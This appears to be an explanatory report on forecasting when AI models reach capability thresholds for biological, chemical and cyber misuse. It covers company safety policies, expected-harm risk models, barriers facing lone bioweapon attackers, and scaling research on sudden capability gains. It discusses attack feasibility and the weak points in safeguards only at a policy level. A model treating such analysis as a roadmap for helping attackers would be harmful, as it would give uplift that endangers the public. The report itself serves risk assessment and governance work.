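# Forecasting when AI models become capable enough for serious misuse

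## Capability thresholds and misuse

Misuse of an AI model means using it deliberately to cause harm, for instance to make a biological or chemical weapon or to break into computer networks. How much damage misuse can do depends partly on how capable the model is. Suppose a person with a little laboratory training follows a chatbot's advice on making a known toxin and fails because the advice contains mistakes. Some years later, a second person with the same aim and skill asks a newer model the same questions and succeeds, because its advice is correct and it helps to diagnose each setback.

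A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI model could make a serious harm feasible. AI companies write these thresholds into their safety policies and test new models against them. To forecast when models will cross them, researchers use threat models of how attacks unfold, studies of how ability grows with the scale of training, tests of the AI models themselves, experiments with people, expert surveys, and records of real misuse.

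### The inability argument

An inability argument is the claim that a model is safe because it cannot help with an attack. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review of twelve companies' safety policies, lists it with two other arguments for a model's safety. One is that protective measures would prevent harm even from a capable model, and the other is that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

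The advantage of arguing that a model is safe because it is incapable is that the argument covers every user at once. If a model really cannot help with an attack, it doesn't matter who is asking, whether they trick it into answering, or whether a thief copies it. But the argument holds only for the model that the developer tested. Each successor needs a new one, and as models improve, the developer will eventually be unable to make it honestly. That point may come with little notice. Stelling and colleagues warn that capabilities can improve rapidly and unpredictably, possibly before adequate protections exist. They also note that the threat can change while the model stays the same, for example when someone writes better software for connecting it to tools.

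OpenAI relied on the inability argument until 2025. Its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), says the company had been confident that its models were safe to deploy because of their "own limitations". Tests up to April 2025 had shown that even the most advanced models, with no protections in place, could not pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI added that it expected this to change soon. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the higher of the policy's two cyber thresholds. On September 1, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it judged Astra had reached that threshold. This was less than seventeen months after the April 2025 statement, and earlier models had reached the lower threshold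 in the meantime.

Once developers can no longer argue that a model is too incapable for serious misuse, safety depends on safeguards, the measures that limit misuse. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), restricting access, and protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft. In June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that without safeguards, people could use Fable 5's abilities in areas like cybersecurity to do serious damage. The company therefore routes queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This partly restores the protection that inability provided, but only if the classifier recognises the query.

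An inability argument also depends on measuring the model's ability accurately, and refusal is one of two things that can distort the measurement. A model that declines to answer a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal. Developers therefore often test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, to measure the underlying ability.

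The other is weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. In an October 2024 review of its safety policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, or sampling several answers and keeping the best. The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. From then on, its policy required testers to match the effort they would expect from real adversaries. This matters most for rule-out tests. A dangerous model would pass these, so failing one is meant to rule out danger, but a model can also fail because the testers did not try hard enough.

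### From knowledge to harm

People who say that a model "can make a bioweapon" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

Question-and-answer tests are a good way to tell whether a model knows the relevant facts. But many of these facts are also in a good library, and carrying out an attack requires more than knowing them.

A capability test measures whether a model can do a task alone, rather than how much it helps a person do it. In cybersecurity, such a test can closely resemble a real attack because the model can act directly on software. In biology, a person normally has to do the physical work, so testing the model alone leaves out a large part of the task.

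Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with only the other resources they have. An excellent model can provide little uplift if the user does not know what to ask or cannot carry out the instructions. Uplift can also be large when the model could never finish the task alone but is good at spotting a beginner's mistakes.

Finally, attackers may actually cause harm, which requires that someone with access tries. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, separate the parts by writing the expected harm from each type of attack as a product:

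expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is the difference between this product with AI and without it, summed over all types of attack. The same uplift can add very different amounts of harm, depending on how many groups attempt an attack. Suppose, hypothetically, that twenty groups a year make an attempt and a model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 5%. Expected successes rise from one every five years to one a year. If only one group makes an attempt every ten years, the same uplift adds one expected success every 250 years. Researchers could not distinguish these two cases from an experiment that measured only the rise from 1% to 5%, even if it did so perfectly.

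AI can also change the other terms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a model as a cyber risk if it significantly lowers the barriers to entry for attackers or significantly increases the impact of their operations. Lower barriers increase the number of attackers and make unskilled ones more likely to succeed. Greater impact means that each successful attack does more damage, including attacks by people who were already competent.

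Companies disagree about which of these quantities a threshold should track. Anterola and colleagues compare OpenAI's cyber thresholds with the one Google DeepMind published in September 2025. OpenAI's depend on what the model can do, while DeepMind's depends on whether the model gives enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale". A model can therefore meet the lower of OpenAI's thresholds without meeting DeepMind's.

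### The wording of the main thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. Anthropic calls these CB-1 and CB-2 in its test reports. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, in each area of risk. The table paraphrases Anthropic's July 2026 wording and OpenAI's April 2025 wording.

| Threshold | User | What the model makes possible | Baseline in the wording |
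|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help to make or obtain, and deploy, known weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None |
| CB-2 (Anthropic) | A well-resourced team | Designing and deploying a novel weapon without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
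| High, biological and chemical (OpenAI) | "Novices": anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Critical, biological and chemical (OpenAI) | An expert; or no one, if the model has the right equipment | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat; or completing the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | None |
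| High, cyber (OpenAI) | Not specified | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | None |
| Critical, cyber (OpenAI) | No one, beyond setting a goal | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems; or planning and executing novel attacks on such targets | None |

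CB-1 and OpenAI's biological High threshold are similar, since both concern weapons that already exist and people with modest training. The higher thresholds match less well. Anthropic's CB-2 concerns weapons that could cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and a team with resources such as millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. OpenAI's higher threshold refers to "an expert", and its general bar for severe harm is thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic has no cybersecurity threshold to compare with OpenAI's. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company put off defining one and then dropped the category from its policy in February 2026, though it still tests its models' cyber abilities.

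Words like "significantly" and "meaningful" leave a great deal to judgement. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, partly because the thresholds often used terms such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Companies also change the wording. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, and in August *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. A forecast that some model will "reach Critical" by a given year is hard to score unless the forecaster specifies which version of the threshold they mean.

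### Why one model can be on both sides

How much a model adds to the risk of serious misuse depends most on who is using it. In its *System Card* (2026), a September test report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon, which meets the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons, so the model did not meet CB-2. The model can supply much of the ordinary competence that a novice lacks, but a well-funded team already has that competence and needs rarer expertise. A trained scientist working alone falls between these cases. Such a person may gain little towards a known weapon, having needed little help, and still be far from a novel one.

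Uplift also depends on the baseline. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, so the gains from successive models add up. Compared with whatever else is available on the day of release, the same model might offer almost nothing new if a rival product already gives equally good help. Both comparisons are legitimate. The first measures the total change since 2021, and the second measures the effect of one more release. Readers who confuse them can be wrongly reassured by a finding of "little uplift" that means only that similar help was already available.

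The risk of misuse also depends on who can access a model and with what safeguards. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The public can therefore do less with the same underlying model. By contrast, anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. Its developer cannot withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards.

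Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm that AI enables by a factor for how users can access the model. The factor is 1 for a public online service, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights, since users can copy and retrain the model and build it into automated tools. The direction of this effect is much easier to defend than its size. The values are their own illustrative assumptions, and they regard the access factor as the part of their cyber model with the weakest evidence.

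### Three dates to forecast

A question like "when will AI be able to help with a serious attack?" can have three different answers.

The earliest date is usually when some model, with good elicitation and no safeguards, can first do what the threshold describes. Developers have found even this date hard to predict for their own models. Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning while a model was still a sixfold scale-up away from danger. The company dropped the fixed margin in October 2024, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the margin should be.

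The next date to forecast is when a particular kind of attacker can use the ability. It depends on release decisions, how well safeguards hold, whether the model is stolen, and how soon an open-weight model catches up. A company's own staff may be able to use the ability months before release, while a novice facing good safeguards may not be able to until years after. When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", and set out the stronger protections around it. The ability existed by then, but whether a criminal could use it depended on those protections.

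The last date, when harm becomes likely, also depends on how many people want to carry out such an attack and how well their targets can defend themselves. Tests of a model don't measure either. Past incidents provide some evidence, but they are a poor guide to the worst attacks. OpenAI accepts that significant safeguards may be necessary against harms that have not yet happened.

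## Risk models of an attack

Company thresholds describe what an AI model can do, such as giving novices "meaningful" help with a known weapon, but not how much danger that help would create. Researchers use risk models to estimate that danger numerically. They break the risk of an attack into factors, such as the number of attempts and the chance of completing each step, and estimate each factor with and without AI.

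The added risk is the difference in expected harm with and without AI. Expected harm per year is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the probability of success and the harm per success. Because these terms multiply, modest changes can combine into a large one. If AI doubled the attempts, tripled the chance of success and raised the harm per success by half, expected harm would be nine times as large.

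### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Some industries set limits on risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of US aviation, where failures that prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. A comparable limit for AI might bar a model from raising the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack by more than a set number of percentage points.

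Risk thresholds are appealing because they concern the harm that people want to avoid. A company that commits to one in advance will also find it harder to persuade itself later that a risk is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They favor this approach because it is easier to test what a model can do than to estimate the risk it poses.

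A risk model makes the conversion between the two. The hardest part is usually estimating the probability of success.

### Multiplying the steps

End-to-end success means completing every step that an attack requires. Its probability, *P*, is the product of the success rates of the steps:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

Here *p*₂ is the chance of completing the second step for someone who has completed the first, and so on. The table shows the result for an imaginary attack with eight steps.

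| Success at each step | Calculation | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5⁸ | 0.4% |
| 80% | 0.8⁸ | 17% |
| 90% | 0.9⁸ | 43% |
| 50%, with three tries at each step | 0.875⁸ | 34% |
| 90% at seven steps, 5% at one | 0.9⁷ × 0.05 | 2.4% |

If an attack has eight steps that must all succeed, raising the chance of success at each step from 50% to 80% makes the whole attack about 43 times as likely to succeed. Steady progress on each step can therefore steeply raise the attack's chance of success, which is one issue in the dispute over whether AI abilities improve suddenly.

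Retries have a similar effect. Someone with three tries fails a step only if all three fail. If each try has a 50% chance of success, that happens one time in eight, so the success rate for the step is 87.5%. An AI model can help by diagnosing what went wrong or by reducing the time and materials each try takes. Software can often retry an attack on a network within seconds, while a failed laboratory experiment may take weeks and use up scarce materials.

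The last row contains a bottleneck, a difficult step that AI does not improve. Suppose AI raises the chance of success at each of the other seven steps from 50% to 90%, but the eighth is a physical task that stays at 5%. The chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from 0.04% to 2.4%. That is about 60 times as likely, but it could not exceed 5% even if AI made the other seven steps certain. The number of attempts determines whether the increase matters.

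The same calculation can be done in reverse, to derive a capability threshold from a tolerable risk. Suppose a regulator will accept at most one additional successful attack per century, and attackers make two attempts a year. AI may then add at most half a percentage point to each attempt's chance of success. If each of the eight steps has a 50% success rate without AI, AI reaches the regulator's limit when it raises that rate to about 55%. The threshold also depends on how often attackers try. If they make only one attempt per decade, AI could raise the success rate of each step to about 75% before reaching the regulator's limit.

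### When steps depend on each other

The product is exact if every success rate is conditional on the earlier steps. But researchers may have only an average for each step, and multiplying averages can give a badly wrong result. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of a surgeon who has succeeded at ten operations. That surgeon is probably a good one, and so has a better than average chance at the eleventh.

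Multiplying the average success rate at each step can greatly underestimate the chance that an attack succeeds if some attackers are better than others at every step. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, and multiplying it across eight steps gives 0.4%. But the skilled half complete all eight steps 43% of the time, so about 22% of all attackers succeed.

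Treating retries as independent, by contrast, overestimates the chance of success. Three independent tries at 50% would give an 87.5% chance of at least one success, but a person who fails because they misunderstand the task will probably fail again for the same reason. In the mixed group above, three tries at one step give an average success rate of about 64%.

If an attacker can complete a step by either of two routes, each with an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75%. A researcher who counts only one route will underestimate the risk. The number of attempts may also depend on the chance of success, since an attack that becomes easier may attract more people.

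To represent such links, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian networks, which diagram how one event changes the probability of others, and copulas, which are functions describing how uncertain quantities vary together. Someone still has to estimate the strength of each link. A simpler precaution is to estimate the steps for one narrowly defined type of attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes specifying six attributes before testing begins: technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

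### Estimating the inputs

Data on harm from AI misuse are scarce, so risk models depend heavily on expert judgement. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure for collecting and combining it:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Describe each scenario by the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage per success.
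3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as scores on a test.
5. Ask experts how the quantities would change if an AI model reached a given score.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of total harm.

The fifth step turns a test result into a risk estimate. The experts use a version of the Delphi method, in which they give estimates, see and discuss the group's answers, and revise their own. For each quantity, they give a most likely value and a range. A computer then draws values from these ranges many times and calculates the harm each time, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The resulting spread of possible outcomes can support a claim such as "if a model scores above this level, we are 90% confident that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year".

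Murray and colleagues value numerical predictions partly because they can be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and actual losses do not change, its makers know that it needs correcting. A prediction that risk will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

The procedure cannot improve the experts' knowledge, and human experts have biases, such as giving too much weight to a recent, highly publicised failure. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the procedure to several kinds of cyberattack but ran a Delphi study with human experts for only one. They experimented with using AI models as substitute experts to produce estimates at scale.

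Indicators also become too easy as AI models improve. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, the main indicators in this work were two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled out Cybench for their own risk model because AI models were scoring about 93%. Once a model can solve nearly every task, further gains in ability barely change its score, so the experts' conversion from scores to harm stops being useful.

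### A cyber threshold from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues used a risk model to look for a minimum cyber threshold that could apply to every company. They started from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. Then they estimated how much harm Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add if it were a public online service.

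The estimate for phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords, assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI. It also assumed that AI would add 20% more, that 12% of the added attempts would succeed, and that each success would cost $10,000, which comes to $19.2 billion a year. Ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, added another $12 billion. The total for all ten kinds of attack was $67.9 billion a year.

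This total counts only the extra attempts. If the criminals behind the original 80 million phishing attempts also used the model, and their success rate rose from the assumed 10% to 12%, phishing alone would add another $16 billion.

The table applies the access multipliers of Anterola and colleagues to the $67.9 billion.

| Access to the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
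| Public service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Developer's staff only | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted customers varies by type of attacker because identity checks would stop most petty criminals but fewer state-backed hackers, who can pose as legitimate customers. Anterola and colleagues present these assumed multipliers as targets for auditors to check and do not claim that any real safeguards perform this well.

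They compared these totals with a limit of $1 billion, taken from California's legal definition of catastrophic risk. To stay below it, safeguards would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. The comparison is rough because the legal figure applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes.

The estimated harm added by public access stays above $1 billion under large changes in the assumptions. With a baseline of $100 billion instead of $500 billion, the added harm is still $13.6 billion. The calculation leaves out AI's benefits to defenders, but even if these cancelled all the added harm from the two least skilled classes of attacker, about $18 billion would remain.

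The total also depends little on the ability that a cyber threshold is supposed to track. Anterola and colleagues measured ability mainly with a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Mythos Preview completed in six runs out of ten. If it had never completed the attack, the estimated harm would still have been $49.9 billion, because most of the total comes from phishing and other simple crimes. A limit of $1 billion therefore could not separate a model that can carry out the whole attack from one that cannot.

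It is also unclear what the six completions imply about real attacks. The calculation uses them to assign a 60% success rate to AI-assisted ransomware and data theft against large companies. But multiplying the step-by-step estimates that Anterola and colleagues took from Barrett and colleagues gives only 8.4%. This may be partly because those estimates describe ransomware against smaller businesses, where the hardest steps are different. Using the lower figure would reduce the estimated harm from these two kinds of attack from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. Anterola and colleagues do not resolve the discrepancy.

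They propose that, at a minimum, a model should need stronger safeguards once its rate of completing the simulated attack is distinguishable from zero. This threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. They argue that it is harder to dispute than a threshold of, say, 5%, and that no model before 2026 had completed the attack. Further thresholds would cover finding unknown flaws and breaking into well-defended targets.

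A model crosses the threshold when the lower end of the confidence interval for its completion rate is above zero. With the method Anterola and colleagues chose, a single success is enough. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of crossing the threshold in ten runs and a 63% chance in a hundred. The computing budget also matters a great deal, because models complete more of the attack when they can work for longer. Anterola and colleagues would fix both in advance. Outsiders could then check whether a model had crossed the threshold, but the choice of threshold would still be a judgement about which ability is dangerous.

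### Three barriers to a lone attacker

Righetti applied a risk model to one biological scenario, in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He chose such small groups partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could make a bigger difference to them. His estimate excludes states, larger groups and weapons that do not spread from person to person.

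He identified three technical barriers and proposed a capability threshold for each. His thresholds are more specific than the companies' because each is defined by a result that an experiment or a panel could produce.

| Barrier | Evidence that AI has lowered it |
|---|---|
| Identifying a virus that could cause an epidemic | Most members of an expert panel judge that a team's design would probably cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19 |
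| Laboratory skill | In a randomised trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who complete a demanding virology task by 10 percentage points |
| Planning, obtaining materials and avoiding detection | In a randomised trial, graduates with AI write plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory on average |

According to the experts he interviewed, no single barrier blocks every attempt today, and removing one would not make success certain. His risk model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with suitable education and money, their chance of laboratory success, their chance of overcoming practical obstacles, the share who would try, the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

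He estimates that if AI lowered the laboratory and planning barriers and nobody took further precautions, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The death figures are averages over many possible years, nearly all without an attack. The ranges are very wide. With AI, the 90% interval for the yearly chance runs from 0.15% to 13%. If AI lowered the remaining barrier as well, expected deaths would reach about 50,000 a year.

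In the two-barrier scenario, the number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. This is because most of the newly capable people do not have doctorates in laboratory biology, and Righetti assumes that they are less likely to attempt an attack than people who do. He also assumes that AI would double the share of non-specialists who try, because an attack would seem more achievable. There is little direct evidence for that assumption, but willingness strongly affects the results. In his simulations, a large rise in either ability or willingness among science graduates leaves expected deaths well below 100,000 a year, while large rises in both bring expected deaths above that level.

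Would-be attackers often give up, which limits how much retries can help. Righetti estimates that, of those who put in a month of effort, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. The median expert he surveyed gave science graduates a 0.8% chance of laboratory success after three months and 7% after a year. Most novices would therefore give up before success becomes more likely. AI would have to help people succeed within their first three to six months to raise the overall success rate much.

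Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting) reviewed the estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic was somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning and may have anchored on it, so their estimates are weaker support than they seem. They also disagreed widely, and in several cases their 90% ranges for the same quantity did not overlap.

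### Why biology has no agreed number

Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a biological threshold in the same way as their cyber one, but concluded that they had too little evidence. In cybersecurity, researchers can compare estimates with breach reports and simulated attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never been attempted, nobody has observed the full chain of steps, and the casualty figures are hypothetical. Expert surveys can produce estimates, but there are no outcomes to check them against.

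Anterola and colleagues found no existing test that covers the whole attack, that independent groups have validated, and that models have not already mastered. Most tests focus on planning and scientific knowledge, where AI already helps a great deal. The bottlenecks are more likely to be obtaining materials, preparing a weapon and delivering it, which depend more on physical work and practical skill.

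These bottlenecks offer some reassurance for now, but attackers may have several ways to complete a step, and laboratory automation and specialised design software could make the physical work easier. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe a possible future threshold, without claiming that anyone can apply it yet. Experts would give a range for how much AI helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. A model would cross the threshold if the chance of success rose by more than a set factor, such as two, in at least a tenth of the simulation runs, and if the gains were concentrated at the bottlenecks.

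Righetti's figures for one scenario are the kind of structured judgement that such a threshold would need, but they are too uncertain to serve as a trigger. They are more useful for showing which evidence would help most. Trials that measure uplift could narrow the estimates of laboratory success. The share of people who would attempt an attack is harder to study, although Righetti notes that government agencies with access to private information may be able to estimate it better.

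## Scaling research on gradual and sudden gains

Risk models estimate the harm that could result from an AI model's ability, but they don't predict when a model will have that ability. Much of the evidence for predicting this comes from scaling research, which studies how AI models change as developers train them with more computing power, data and parameters. One measure improves so regularly that developers can forecast it before training starts. Particular skills are much harder to forecast, and since 2022 researchers have argued about whether they appear suddenly.

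### Why loss is predictable and skills are not

A language model first learns by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Researchers measure its prediction error, or loss, on text it has not seen. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that gives the right token a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11. Loss measured this way is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

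Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in training compute, the number of calculations used in training:

loss ∝ compute^−0.05

Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, wherever on the curve a developer starts. Some of the trends they measured held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a fuller formula:

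loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The formula implied that developers were building models too large for their data. To test this, the researchers trained a model called Chinchilla using as much compute as the earlier Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and far more text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most tests. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described a longer extrapolation, in which OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

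None of this predicts when a model will first produce a working cyberattack. Loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, and any one dangerous skill affects very few of them. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a smooth loss curve could even be the sum of thousands of small jumps, as a model learns many small skills one at a time, starting with those it needs most often. If this account is right, a forecaster can know a future model's loss almost exactly and still not know which skills it will have.

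### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the contrast between gradual and sudden gains with three-digit addition. Among OpenAI's GPT-3 models, those with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%.

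Later that year, Wei, Tay and colleagues collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones lack it, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² calculations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored no better than chance, but Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored above it. A researcher who had stopped at GPT-3 might reasonably have concluded that more scale would not help.

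*Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) introduced BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks. Tasks that improved gradually usually drew on knowledge or memory, while those that improved suddenly often had several steps or a scoring rule that gave no credit for a near miss.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that scoring was the main cause of apparently sudden gains, because all-or-nothing marking can turn steady improvement into a jump. If a model must get every digit of a five-digit answer right to earn a mark, raising its accuracy on each digit from 50% to 90% raises its score from 3% to 59%. Small gains at each step of an attack can greatly raise the chance that the whole attack succeeds for the same reason.

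"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) tests whether sudden gains come from how ability is measured. When the researchers re-scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, the jumps became smooth curves. When they used larger sets of questions, small models that had seemed to score zero beat chance. In BIG-bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the model ranked the correct option first. The researchers also created "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

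Wei replied in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that giving no credit for nearly correct answers is often the right way to score a model. Someone who asks for a sum, for example, has little use for an answer that is almost right.

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. Models with the same loss did about equally well on a task, whatever their size. On some tasks, including MMLU and school mathematics problems, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. On the multiple-choice tests, this threshold remained when the researchers switched to a continuous score. Loss may therefore be a better guide to skills than size or compute. But the researchers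 found the threshold only by training models that crossed it, and the 2.2 figure applies only to their training text and method of splitting it into tokens.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) also found that scoring methods do not fully explain sudden gains. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, they had small models attempt each problem repeatedly until one attempt passed, which let them measure success rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect. Many apparent jumps became smooth lines. On some tasks, however, the success rate improved faster and faster with scale, and a standard scaling law could not fit it.

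Some sudden gains may also be due to chance. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same small models many times from different random starting points. On some synthetic tasks, each run either learned the skill or largely failed to. The share of runs that succeeded rose gradually with model size, but a developer that trains only one model of each size, as is normal for the largest models, could see a sudden jump.

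How tasks were scored explains many of the jumps in performance that researchers reported in 2022, but probably not all of them. For forecasting, whether another measurement would have predicted a jump matters more than whether the jump is "real".

### Attacks as all-or-nothing tests

Many attacks are all-or-nothing, like the scoring rule that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. An attacker who completes nine of the ten steps for making a toxin still has no toxin. For these attacks, a jump in a model's all-or-nothing score is also a jump in the attack's feasibility, so calling it a "mirage" is misleading.

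Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, described a similar effect in everyday software development. Two models released in November 2025, he wrote, improved incrementally "in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", after which much harder coding problems became practical. This is one user's impression, but it is consistent with how small gains in reliability at each step can greatly increase the chance of completing a task with many steps.

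The research of Schaeffer and colleagues also implies that if end-to-end success jumps because success at each step rises smoothly, forecasters can anticipate the jump by measuring the steps. For the simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues used, a record of completions alone would have contained only zeros until 2026, so a record of how far each model got would have been more useful.

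Step-by-step measurement works only if testers know what the steps are and can test the hardest ones. This is easier for software than for laboratory work, which depends on manual skill. Step-by-step measurement also fails if the model lacks an ability needed to connect the steps, such as noticing an early mistake and going back to fix it.

Some harms rise smoothly as models improve. Phishing consists of millions of separate attempts, so a small improvement in the success rate produces a roughly proportional increase in losses. Attacks can also partly succeed, as when an intruder fails to lock a company's files but still steals some of them. And because attackers differ in skill, models may make an attack feasible for trained scientists a year before they make it feasible for novices. The total number of successful attacks would then grow more gradually than any one group's chances of success.

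### Methods for predicting a skill

The most common method starts from small models and has two stages, one for loss and one for the skill:

1. Train a series of small models with the recipe planned for the large one.
2. Fit a curve from training compute to the loss on the correct answers to the test's questions.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy on the test.
4. Put the large model's planned compute into the first curve, and the resulting loss into the second.

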